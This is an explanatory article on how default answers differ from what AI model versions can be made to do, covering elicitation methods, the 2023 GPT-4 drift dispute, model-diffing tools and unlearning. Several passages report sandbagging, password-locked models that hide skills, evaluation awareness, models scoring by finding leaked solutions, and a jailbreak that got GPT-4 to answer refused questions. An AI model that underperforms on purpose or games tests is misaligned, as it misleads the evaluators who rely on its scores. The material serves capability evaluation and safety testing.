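# Default behaviour and elicitable capability: comparing two versions of an AI model

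## What is the difference between what a model does by default and what it can be made to do?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Billions of numbers called weights determine what it writes, and a developer sets them by training. In pretraining, the developer fits the weights to very large bodies of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training. It consists of fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which a program or a person scores the model's outputs and training shifts the weights towards outputs that score well. Post-training turns a base model into a product that follows instructions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone.

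Developers often update AI models. A version is a model as it stands at one time, and an update is any change to its weights, settings or surrounding software that produces the next version. To find out what an update did, evaluators can run a default comparison, in which they give both versions the same ordinary prompts under their normal settings and look at how the answers differ. They can also run an elicited comparison, in which they work hard to get the best possible performance out of each version and compare the results. The two methods can lead to different conclusions. This matters most when the worry is misuse, because people who want a model's help with an attack have a strong reason to go beyond ordinary prompts.

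### Kinds of update

Updates can change a model by very different amounts, as two releases from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, weeks apart in 2026, show. In August the company updated its V4 Flash model. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the update an impressive fine-tune, meaning new post-training on an existing model. In September DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, announcing a new architecture, new pretraining methods and larger-scale reinforcement learning (DeepSeek, 2026). V4.1-Flash was a new base model, yet the version number rose by only a tenth, so a model's name is a poor guide to how much has changed.

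Compression is a third kind. The most common form, quantisation, stores each weight with fewer digits, which makes the model cost less to run but may reduce its quality. A provider can do this without announcing it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns in its guidance for outside testers, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), that different providers may serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities.

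Other updates don't change the weights. A developer can rewrite the system prompt (the instructions placed before every conversation), add or remove tools such as a web browser, or change the reasoning effort, which is how much intermediate working the model produces before it answers. Anthropic made several such changes to its coding product Claude Code in spring 2026, and users complained that the model had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three causes. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits made the interface look frozen. On March 26, it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had once been idle for over an hour. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task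 needed more. When engineers later tested the prompt by removing lines one at a time, one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models with this line in place. Anthropic had reversed all three changes by April 20. Outside developers who used the same models through the programming interface saw no change.

### From a plain prompt to fine-tuning

Default behaviour is how a version responds to ordinary prompts under its normal settings. Elicitation is a deliberate effort to get a model's best performance on a task, and an elicitation recipe is the combination of prompts, settings, tools and training used in one test. Testers do this because a model may have capabilities that it "does not display under default settings", as NAAIMES puts it. NAAIMES uses "elicitation" a little more broadly, for tuning a test to whatever level of performance its purpose requires, which may be typical performance.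 When the question is how dangerous a model is, the relevant level is its best performance.

Solving cryptic crossword clues is a harmless example. Each clue contains a definition of the answer and wordplay that leads to the same word, and the solver knows how many letters to find. A tester can measure a model's default behaviour by pasting each of 100 unpublished clues into a chat window with the words "Solve this clue" and counting the correct answers.

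The easiest improvement is to reword the prompt. The tester explains that the definition sits at one end of the clue and the wordplay in the rest, asks the model to identify both, and tells it to check the letter count before answering. The next step is few-shot prompting, in which the tester puts worked examples, here five solved clues with explanations, before the new clue. In a related method, response prefill, the tester writes the first words of the model's answer ("The definition is...") and the model continues from there. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) groups worked examples and prefill as methods that modify only the input.

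A model can also do more when it is allowed repeated attempts. If it solves a given crossword clue one time in five, ten independent tries give a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, that at least one is right. Testers call this scoring rule pass@k, where k is the number of tries allowed. Success under this rule counts as an ability only if somebody can tell the right answers from the wrong ones. In a crossword, the letters from crossing words rule out many wrong answers. A criminal testing a program meant to break into a computer has an even better check, because the program either gets in or fails. Where each try is slow or expensive to check, as in laboratory work, a high pass@k score is much weaker evidence of what a user could achieve.

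The tester can also raise the reasoning effort, which gives the model room to try several candidate definitions and reject most of them. According to NAAIMES, higher effort generally improves performance at a higher cost, and the improvement varies by subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics.

Next, the tester gives the model tools, such as a dictionary it can search by pattern (seven letters, third letter R) and a small program that finds anagrams. The tester then builds a scaffold, also called a harness, around these tools. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory, planning steps or retries. Here it would store the whole grid, give the model crossing letters as answers are filled in, and return to a clue when two answers clash. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British AI Security Institute, also lists set-ups in which several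 copies of a model criticise each other's answers. The Institute cites research in which the gains from elicitation were comparable to those from a five- to twenty-fold increase in the computing power used for training.

The last step is fine-tuning. The tester trains the model on thousands of solved clues and then gives it the 100 new ones. Unlike the earlier steps, this changes the weights, so the tester needs either a copy of them or a fine-tuning service from the developer. Fine-tuning can also bring out abilities that prompting may miss. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) tested when fine-tuning is enough, on the premise that simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do. It used models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* found that prompting could recover hidden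 abilities on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning recovered the hidden ability of the paper's most resistant model. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) still describes fine-tuning as a strong approach and the most widely adopted one. All three works used models built or instructed to underperform, so they show how well the techniques work against concealment but not how often ordinary models conceal anything. The order of the steps is only a rough ranking, because testers can combine them, and *The Elicitation Game* suggests that combinations do better.

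A released model will probably decline a request for help with a weapon, which shows how it behaves by default but almost nothing about what it knows. Testers therefore prefer to measure capability on a helpful-only version, which is trained without refusals. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the industry body the Frontier Model Forum, explains that even attackers with few resources can get past refusals with cleverly worded prompts or basic fine-tuning, so a test that stops at the refusal measures an obstacle they would remove. Sandbagging and evaluation awareness can also lower a score. Sandbagging means performing below one's ability in a test, whether because of instructions, training or the model's own choice. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change how it behaves.

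### Scores, budgets and lower bounds

A little notation keeps these ideas apart. Let S(v, e) be the score of version v under recipe e, and let e0 be the default recipe: ordinary prompts and whatever settings the version ships with. The default score is then S(v, e0). The elicitable capability C(v) is the largest S(v, e) that elicitation within a stated budget could reach:

C(v) = max S(v, e), over every recipe e that the budget allows.

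The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model got on a test and the score it would get if testers tried harder to draw out its ability. Suppose an old version solves 30 of the 100 clues by default and 55 with the best method the testers found, while the new version solves 30 by default and 80 with the best method. The new version solves no more clues than the old one by default, but 25 more under elicitation.

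C(v) is defined only for a stated budget, because more money, time or skill allows more recipes. For dangerous tasks, the natural budget is that of the people one is worried about. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a set of commitments for makers of the most capable general-purpose models, requires signatories at least to match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the scenario under study. The code's separate rules on hostile operations show what a stated budget could look like. They describe one kind of attacker as a non-state group roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals, with several months and up to €1 million.

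Testers then use a team of their own to play the attacker. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, assesses whether such a team is adequate by comparing its labour and skill with the attackers'. For example, a hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch the likely pool of lone-wolf terrorists. The comparison gets harder once anyone can download the weights, since no team can represent the whole research community and whatever it may invent later. The Frontier Model Forum notes that capabilities out of reach at launch may come within reach months later as prompting and tools improve, so C(v) can rise without any change to the model. Developers may therefore treat a result as valid for a limited period.

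Every recipe a tester tries within the budget satisfies S(v, e) ≤ C(v), because C(v) is the maximum, so each score is a lower bound on what the model can do. If the model solves 60 clues under some recipe, it can solve at least 60, even if it fails in later tests. If it solves 20, a better recipe might still bring 70. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives this as the first use of tests, since a completed task establishes that the system can do at least that much. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave models larger budgets of text and let them resubmit answers, all inside one simple scaffold. It presents its results as a "conservative lower bound", since more elaborate search methods might change the scores materially.

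The inequality holds for a version's true average score, which a test only estimates. A score of 60 on 100 clues has a standard error of about five, and a model whose true rate was 52% would score 60 or better roughly one time in fifteen. Reporting the best of many recipes inflates the estimate, because the top score is partly due to luck, so testers should measure the chosen recipe again on questions they did not use to choose it. They should also check that the model solved the task. NAAIMES lists ways in which models score without doing so, such as finding the answers online or in solution files left in the test environment.

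### Inability claims, and the two questions

An inability claim is the claim that a model cannot do a specified harmful task well enough to matter, even when others try to make it. Developers make such claims because their own safety rules depend on them. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have published frameworks that list capabilities they consider intolerable without protection, such as significantly helping people with basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. A capability threshold, T, is the level of performance at which a developer or rule requires stronger safeguards. If testing supports the conclusion that a model falls short of T, the developer can argue that the risk is low enough without those safeguards. The inability claim is therefore C(v) < T. Test scores are lower bounds on C(v), so a low score supports the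 claim only together with an argument that the testers' effort came close to what a real adversary could manage.

An update therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether users will notice a difference, which concerns S(v, e0) and can be answered with a default comparison. The 2023 dispute over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse was about this question. The second is whether someone can now do more harm with the model, which concerns C(v), and only an elicited comparison provides evidence about it. In the Claude Code case, users plainly noticed a difference, but the lower reasoning effort did not reduce the best the models could do, since anyone could turn the setting back up or call the models directly.

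The two questions also need different test designs. NAAIMES recommends grading outputs by the same criteria in every case but choosing prompts to fit the purpose. To learn how well one prompt works on two models, the evaluator keeps the prompt and settings the same. Learning what each model is capable of requires finding the conditions that suit it, because a poor result with one prompt reveals little about what the model could do with a better one.

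## What does comparing two versions' ordinary answers show?

The best-known comparison of two versions' ordinary answers dates from 2023. OpenAI has since retired the models, but researchers on both sides of the dispute over the results published enough detail to show what such a comparison can detect and how easily people read too much into it.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, updated it in June, and for a while offered both versions to programmers as dated snapshots. In *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) asked both snapshots, and two snapshots of the older GPT-3.5, the same questions on eight tasks. They kept the default system prompt and set the temperature to 0.1, close to the minimum, so that there was little randomness in the choice of each word.

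GPT-4's results changed a lot in the three months from March to June. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, and its average answer on that task shrank from 638.3 characters to 3.9. The share of its programs that passed their tests exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%. It directly answered 21% of 100 sensitive questions in March and 5% in June, and its response rate on an opinion survey fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. Its score on a medical licensing exam fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, while its score on visual puzzles rose by about two points. GPT-3.5's results often changed in the opposite direction. It became much better at the prime number task and answered slightly more of the sensitive questions (8%, up from 2%).

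Much of the fall in GPT-4's coding score came from formatting. The researchers gave each version the 50 newest easy problems on LeetCode, a programming practice site, asked for the code only, and sent each reply unedited to the site's automatic judge. The June version kept adding the marks that make a chat window display text as code, and the judge rejected programs that contained them. When the researchers removed everything except the code, the June version passed 70% of the problems, while the March version still passed 52%. So GPT-4 had become much worse at following the instruction "the code only" and probably somewhat better at programming, though a gain of nine problems out of 50 is only suggestive.

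On another task, the June version benefited from the format of its replies. The researchers ran each model in a program built with LangChain, a popular software framework, that searched Wikipedia to answer questions requiring several facts. The share of GPT-4's answers that exactly matched the reference rose from 1.2% for the March version to 37.8% for the June version. LangChain required every reply to follow a fixed format, and in one example the March version found the right answer but ignored the format, so the program returned an error. Part of the apparent improvement may be that the June version's replies suited the software better.

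Chen and colleagues also tried a simple form of elicitation on the sensitive questions, using a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals. They copied a popular one that casts the model as an amoral character in a story. With it, GPT-4 answered 78% of the questions in March and 31% in June. The update had made GPT-4 harder to trick with that prompt, but someone who saw only the June result for plain questions, 5%, would have underestimated by a factor of six how many it would answer when given a prompt from the internet.

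A model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, so some differences between two versions' answers do not come from the update. To measure this on the opinion survey, the researchers ran each version of GPT-3.5 twice, and the two runs disagreed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the versions, 27% of opinions changed, well beyond what chance would produce.

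### One prompt, different gains

The prompts for the prime number task included the words "think step by step", a standard way to get a model to write out its reasoning. The researchers ran this task with and without those words, and did the same with a second task, counting the "happy" numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits leads to 1. For example, 19 leads to 82, 68, 100 and then 1.

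| Accuracy | March, plain prompt | March, step by step | June, plain prompt | June, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, primes | 59.6% | 84.0% | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| GPT-4, happy numbers | 27.0% | 83.6% | 32.0% | 35.2% |
| GPT-3.5, happy numbers | 32.2% | 30.6% | 27.6% | 48.2% |

On primes, the instruction added 24.4 percentage points to GPT-4's score in March and 0.1 in June. The June version mostly didn't write out any steps, since its replies averaged 3.9 characters, about the length of "[No]". The headline fall from 84.0% to 51.1% therefore compares a version that worked through the problem in writing with one that mostly did not. With the plain prompt, the score fell from 59.6% to 51.0%, about a quarter as much.

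On happy numbers, which version looks better depends on the prompt. Without an instruction to reason step by step, the June version of GPT-4 leads by 5.0 points, and with it the March version leads by 48.4. For GPT-3.5 the order is reversed, with March ahead by 4.6 points without the instruction and June ahead by 17.6 with it. The difference between S(new, e) and S(old, e) can therefore change sign when e changes. A prompt that suits one version may do little for the next, and whole elicitation recipes can also fail to carry over.

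### Had GPT-4 lost an ability?

Most people first encountered this research through its initial release in July 2023, which covered four tasks. All 500 numbers in its prime number test were prime. GPT-4's score on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy had "plummeted", and, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, journalists asked in other headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

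The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023). They ran the same test on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost every number prime and the June version called almost every number composite, so the update had switched the model's habitual guess.

Simple arithmetic shows why a test made only of primes is misleading here. Suppose a model answers "prime" a fraction g of the time, whatever the number. It scores g on primes and 1 − g on composites, so on an equal mix it scores ½g + ½(1 − g) = 50% for every value of g. An update that moves g from 0.976 to 0.024 lowers the score on primes by 95 points but leaves the score on the equal mix at 50%.

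Narayanan and Kapoor made a related complaint about the code test, which in the first release checked only whether programs ran unedited, not whether the code was correct. They accepted that GPT-4's behaviour had changed and that this could break software built on it. But on whether the model had lost ability, they wrote, "None of it suggests a degradation in capability."

Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism of the first release was sound, and the final version added composite numbers and the stripped-code test. But they also called all four models "equally awful" at the prime number task, which does not fit the March version's 84.0% in the final paper. The likely reason is the choice of composites. They used numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 that are products of two primes and have no factor below 30, so that a model could not succeed through shortcuts such as looking at the last digit. Only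 about one in twenty composites in that range has no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs evenly from all composites, more than half of which are even, and a few written trial divisions catch most of them. The March version often wrote out such divisions, with some mistakes, and the June version had largely stopped.

The June version's ordinary answers were worse on a fair mix of numbers, but the evidence doesn't show whether its ability had also declined. Narayanan and Kapoor had good reason to say that the paper did not demonstrate a loss of ability. A Scientific American article reports Kapoor's somewhat stronger view that GPT-4's real capacity to identify primes probably had not changed. Supporting that view would have required getting the June version to perform as well as the March version at its best, which neither side seriously attempted.

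The obstacle was only that the June version did not respond to one standard phrase, a failure that Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced. Letting the model write and run a short program, one of the elicitation methods described earlier, would probably have been enough to get around this. A check for primes takes only a few lines, and the June version could solve 70% of easy programming problems.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that ability should stay stable because a model acquires its capabilities in pretraining, which costs too much to repeat, while the cheaper fine-tuning that follows mostly changes how it behaves. That was a reasonable assumption about a three-month update in 2023, though not a measurement. It is less safe today, when a minor release such as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash can have a new base model.

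Outsiders can no longer run the missing test through OpenAI's programming interface. A help page from the automation company Make, *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, gives that date for the end of the March snapshot, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* listed the June one for shutdown on October 23, 2026. Make also warned customers that their workflows might still show an old model's name while using GPT-4.1. That would be a silent update of the kind Chen and colleagues set out to detect.

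### Using language models to find the differences

Chen and colleagues chose their eight tasks in advance, so they could find changes only on those tasks. Researchers have since automated part of the search. *VibeCheck* (2024), an early system, used language models to propose qualitative differences between two models' answers, then checked how well those differences predicted which model had written a given answer. Several groups developed the idea further in 2026.

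Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from a public set of real chatbot conversations. A language model listed the differences between each pair of answers. They then grouped similar differences into clusters, and a language model summarised each cluster as one hypothesis, such as "the preview version uses tables more". To check each hypothesis, a language model judged answers to 500 new prompts. The researchers recorded how often the behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often the hypothesis named the right model.

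The researchers applied the method to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the stable release and a preview from September 2025, and found changes that Google had not documented. The stable version was more conversational, while the preview used more structure. The share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and the share with formatted equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. They confirmed both increases by counting, without relying on the judge.

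The method also failed on a model that others had fine-tuned to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Both this method and a rival method that analyses the answers using a second model's internal features missed the assumption. They did detect that the fine-tuned model wrote shorter and less detailed answers, but this was only a side effect of the training. The researchers found that few of the 1,000 prompts could have brought the assumption out, and that it never showed in the answers.

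A fixed set of prompts will usually miss rare behaviour. If an update adds a behaviour that appears in one ordinary conversation in 10,000, the chance that it appears at least once in 1,000 prompts is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. Even if it appeared once, that single instance would not form a cluster.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to get round this in 2026 by letting a language model write its own prompts. Their "diffing agent" can question both models for up to ten turns, requesting up to five answers to each prompt at a time, and must report no difference if the evidence does not support its ideas. The team ran it 50 times on each pair of models. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro often added suicide helplines to refusals about weapons or violence, even when nobody had mentioned self-harm, while Gemini 3 Pro gave a short standard refusal. When asked for an enthusiastic tone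 in writing such as a diary entry, the newer model added emojis and the older one used capital letters and exclamation marks. Gemini 3 Flash met exact word counts that Gemini 2.5 Flash often missed.

The team also tested the agent on cases where they knew the answer. It rarely reported a difference between two identical models. When the researchers gave one model a hidden conditional instruction, such as to reply in French to prompts under 30 words, the agent was better at describing the changed behaviour than at working out what triggered it. When they gave the agent the model that assumes its user is a woman, it missed the assumption too, although asking that model what to wear to a wedding can reveal it.

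The researchers attribute this to the test model. Its fine-tuning had damaged it in several more obvious ways, and the agent reported those, apparently correctly. That explanation is fair, but not very reassuring for anyone who wants to audit real updates, which also change many things at once. A worrying change could be less obvious than an increased use of tables.

What these tools find also depends on the prompts used. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) compared a small Llama model with a copy that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With prompts about personality and values, their program proposed 135 differences, but none passed its statistical check. With sentence openings about named people and things, an average of ten out of 50 passed, mostly because the altered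 model had become vaguer and less accurate.

In another test, the same program compared a model before and after the researchers edited ten facts in its weights. The model's answers to a standard benchmark of yes-or-no personality questions barely changed. But in longer answers, the edited model repeatedly brought up Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, which matched the content of some of the edits, and was more willing to justify harm or deception. Pope and colleagues note that their method uses typical answers and may miss failures that are rare or that appear only when an adversary provokes them.

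Many of the differences on a list may also not be real. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, studied methods in which a language model searches for patterns in another model's behaviour and chooses which to report. Between about 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false, judging by whether they held up in 100 fresh trials. Adding a statistical test cut this rate to around the 10% target, but the methods then found on average 36% fewer true patterns with the same number of queries. Most of this work studied single models, but comparing versions carries the same risk, so Pope and colleagues and Kempf and colleagues test their hypotheses on new prompts.

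Some researchers compare more than the models' answers. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that two models assign to each possible next word, which can differ even when their text looks the same. A research project at Anthropic compares models' internal workings.

### What a default comparison is good for

Comparing two versions' ordinary answers can show whether an update has broken something that used to work. In *Alteron*, Hossain, Chowdhury and Fuad (2026) compared successive versions of text classifiers, programs that sort text into categories. They altered the inputs in ways that should have had a predictable effect on the answer. Over three updates they found 16 regressions, 11 serious enough to block a release. They concluded that an update can introduce such faults while preserving overall performance.

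Format faults like GPT-4's code marks still occur. Willison (2026) passes on a report from a programmer working on Pi, a scaffold for coding, that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes added invented fields when they called Pi's editing tool. The edit itself was usually right, but Pi rejected the request because of the extra fields. Older Claude models did not do this. The programmer's theory is that Anthropic trained the newer models on the editing tools in its own product, Claude Code, which would make them better with those tools and clumsier with others. For a company that runs Pi, the default comparison gives the relevant answer, even if the models' programming ability has improved.

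*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found similar faults in a small manual test of several Claude versions. Some added explanations when the prompt asked for code only, and one wrote JavaScript when the task called for Python. One model's database function passed every test one day and failed one the next, which the authors took as a sign of silent changes to the service. A single failure could equally be chance, so anyone repeating such a test should run each prompt several times and first compare the old version with itself, as Chen and colleagues did.

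A developer also needs ordinary prompts to find out whether an update has made its model preachy or too quick to refuse harmless medical questions. The same prompts can show that a safeguard has weakened, for example if the new version answers plain requests that the old one declined. They reveal much less about how well the safeguard resists someone trying to get past it, as GPT-4's answers to the jailbreak showed.

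The case for ordinary prompts is strongest when testers want to know what a model tends to do without being pushed. Kempf and colleagues tested their method on a model that had learned to give risky financial advice and, as a result, also gave harmful advice on other subjects. On the new prompts, harmful advice appeared in only 3.4% of cases, and it always came from the altered model. A tester who works hard enough can get bad advice out of many models, so an elicited comparison might have shown little difference between this model and the original, even though only the altered one would have given harmful advice to users who hadn't asked for it.

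A default comparison can also disprove a claim that the new version can't do a dangerous task, because even a default score is a lower bound on C(v). If the new version completes the task in response to a plain request, the claim is false, but a refusal or a failure leaves it undecided.

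## How can ordinary answers stay the same while capability changes?

Suppose the old and new versions of a model give the same answers, word for word, to 1,000 ordinary prompts. An evaluator still can't tell how much their elicitable capability differs. Matching answers establish only that S(old, e0) = S(new, e0), and C(v) covers many recipes besides the default. If both versions have a default score of 30, one version's C could be 30 and the other's 95. For example, a model trained to hide a skill behind a password can answer every ordinary prompt the same way as a model that never had the skill.

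Adding prompts helps only up to a point. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) proves that, for any cap on the number of trials, there is a rate of harm so low that finding no harmful answers is not informative evidence of safety, however varied the prompts. The theorem assumes roughly independent trials at a fixed rate. Even unlimited ordinary prompts would leave out the tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning that C(v) covers. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026), tests that include them still do not establish an upper limit on capability unless the model cooperates.

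A hidden gain in capability can happen in several ordinary ways, but how likely one is after any particular update depends on how developers train and test their models.

### Refusals that hide growing knowledge

If a new version has learned more chemistry but still refuses questions about chemical weapons, anyone who asks those questions plainly will get the same refusals as before. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, studied the capability that refusals can hide in five of Meta's Llama models. They measured knowledge with multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, worded mildly enough that models rarely refuse them. They had a language model rewrite these as open questions resembling dangerous requests, and kept the 39 that a safety filter flagged as unsafe. They also trained a copy of each model to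 comply with nearly any request, as a stand-in for a helpful-only version.

| Model | Multiple-choice questions right | Open questions refused | Open questions right | Open questions right, compliant copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 74% | 15% | 5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28% | 84% | 18% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 80% | 18% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64% | 46% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | 64% | 15% | 23% |

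Multiple-choice accuracy rises from about the 25% expected from guessing to 66%, while the released models' scores on the open questions stay between 15% and 18%. The last two rows are the closest example of an update, since Meta released one 70-billion-weight model after the other. Their default scores are identical, but their compliant copies went from six right answers to nine.

Bowen and colleagues rightly put little trust in the open-question scores. With 39 questions, three more right answers could easily be luck. The automatic grader also made mistakes, since it gave the 3B model 18% although that model refused 84% of the questions. The multiple-choice results are more reliable, and they show no change in Llama 3.1 70B's measured knowledge after its refusals were removed. The compliant copy refused 6% of a separate set of harmful requests, against 85% for the original, but both scored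 64% on the chemistry test.

Commercial models from 2024 also behaved alike despite differing in capability. OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro all complied with only 10–15% of the dangerous requests, but on the multiple-choice test o1 scored 70–75%, Claude 55% and Gemini 45%. Refusal rates alone would not have distinguished the three models, although o1's safety depended much more on its refusals holding.

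For this reason, Bowen and colleagues want developers to test each model both before and after adding safety mitigations, such as refusal training and output filters. They argue that refusal tests are useful even when the unprotected model lacks the dangerous ability, because the results show whether the safeguards will be ready for a more capable successor. Testing the unprotected model is also useful when the protected one reliably refuses. After an update, a developer who tested only the old version's refusals has no baseline for telling whether the model's underlying knowledge has grown.

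Their review found that companies rarely reported both kinds of test. Some outside testers now get access to both kinds of model. For its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the biosecurity group SecureBio received OpenAI's launch candidate and a "railfree", or helpful-only, version of the same checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights).

Short answers can hide a skill, just as refusals can. A version that tends to answer in a word or two, as GPT-4 did on prime numbers in June 2023, may never write out the steps that a harder problem needs, even if it has become much better at them.

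### Tests that neither version can pass

Two versions can also look the same because a poor prompt or a hard task makes both score about zero. Suppose the old version cannot solve a task and the new one solves it once in 500 tries. A tester who gives each version 100 tries has an 82% chance (0.998¹⁰⁰) of seeing no success from either. An attacker who can make thousands of tries and recognise a working answer would find the difference. Qu (2026) points out in *Primitives and Paths* that finite sampling cannot distinguish a probability of zero from a very small one, so a finding that a model never succeeds holds only for a stated budget and sampling method.

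A model can score poorly on questions it is able to solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) identified 25 school mathematics questions that a base model answered correctly at least once, but in fewer than 5% of its attempts. They read the working by hand to rule out lucky guesses, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the questions. A test with one attempt per question would have recorded nearly all 25 as failures.

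Two models that both score zero may also need very different amounts of training to succeed. Qu trained small language models on artificial tasks that chain several simple operations. Some checkpoints could perform each operation reliably but never produced a complete solution, and reinforcement learning did not help them because there were no successes to reward. After a modest amount of training on complete chains, they succeeded occasionally, and reinforcement learning then brought large gains. If the elicitation budget includes fine-tuning, a model that can already do each step has a much higher C than one that can't, even though both fail the full task. Qu's remedy is to test the steps separately, which a tester can also do when a full task yields only zeros.

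A weak prompt may also fail to bring out information the model has already worked out. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained simple classifiers to predict from the internal states of four open models what kind of outside help a request needed, such as looking something up or changing a record. The classifiers were right 92.5–94.8% of the time. The models did substantially worse when given four examples and asked to name the category. A classifier's success does not prove that the model could use the information, so this is weaker evidence of capability than a problem the model has solved.

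### Skills that need time, tools or effort

Ordinary use often consists of short questions, while many of the tasks that worry evaluators take many steps. Small gains in reliability compound over a long task. A version that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes a 50-step task without an error about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time does so about 61% of the time. On 100 single-step questions, the two versions would score about 95 and 99, and chance could hide that difference, even though the second version would finish the long task nearly eight times as often.

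Limits on answer length matter too. As DeepSeek (2025) trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, the model's working grew steadily longer and its accuracy rose. The company at first cut off each attempt at 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words), then doubled the limit at step 8,200 of 10,400, after which accuracy and length both jumped. A test that cut such a model off after a few hundred tokens would probably miss much of what the training added.

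Developers now sell some of these settings as separate products. OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses parallel computation while it answers. A low score in the ordinary setting therefore does not show that the model would score low in the "pro" setting. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, concludes that a capability claim "is really just a claim about a testing configuration" if it omits how the testers elicited the capability.

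A gain may also appear mainly on long tasks. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, describes its Composer 2.5 model (May 2026) as better than Composer 2 "at sustained work on long-running tasks". An evaluator who compared the two on requests for single functions could easily miss that part of the improvement.

### Changed answers, unchanged skill

Answers can also change while the model's weights stay the same. Claude Code's answers got worse in spring 2026, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the weights never changed. Anthropic reports that its own evaluations did not at first reproduce the problems, and that the three faults together looked like a broad, inconsistent decline because each affected different users at different times.

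Changing the weights does not necessarily change the skill either. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, studied this in models small enough to examine internally. They trained a small network to count how often given letters appeared in a string, then fine-tuned it to count only the letter b. In the fine-tuning data, b always appeared exactly once more than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one. Afterwards it seemed to have lost the ability to report the number of a's, but removing between 5 and 15 neurons restored that ability. Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning adds on top of an existing skill.

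They also trained small models to write children's stories with plot twists, fine-tuned them to stop including twists, and then retrained them to start again. As a control, they trained a model on stories without twists and then taught it to write them. The control included twists in 12% of its stories at the start and 31% after 30 training steps. Two of the six fine-tuned models also started at 12%, but reached 56% and 44% in the same number of steps. The other four were still writing twists in 31–69% of their stories before any retraining, so fine-tuning had not hidden the skill well in those models. The control learned the skill more slowly than the fine-tuned models recovered it, but after 3,000 steps it had reached 81%, about the same as the rest.

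### Unlearning and filtered data

These experiments predate most current systems and used very small models, but later work on unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget chosen material, points to the same conclusion. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) describes a six-billion-weight model whose score on the chosen material fell from 78.90 to 0.00 after unlearning. Several attempts to recover the material through prompts failed, as did one through quantisation, but brief retraining brought the score back to 78.21. An evaluator who had used only prompts, even adversarial ones, would have concluded that the model no longer had the knowledge.

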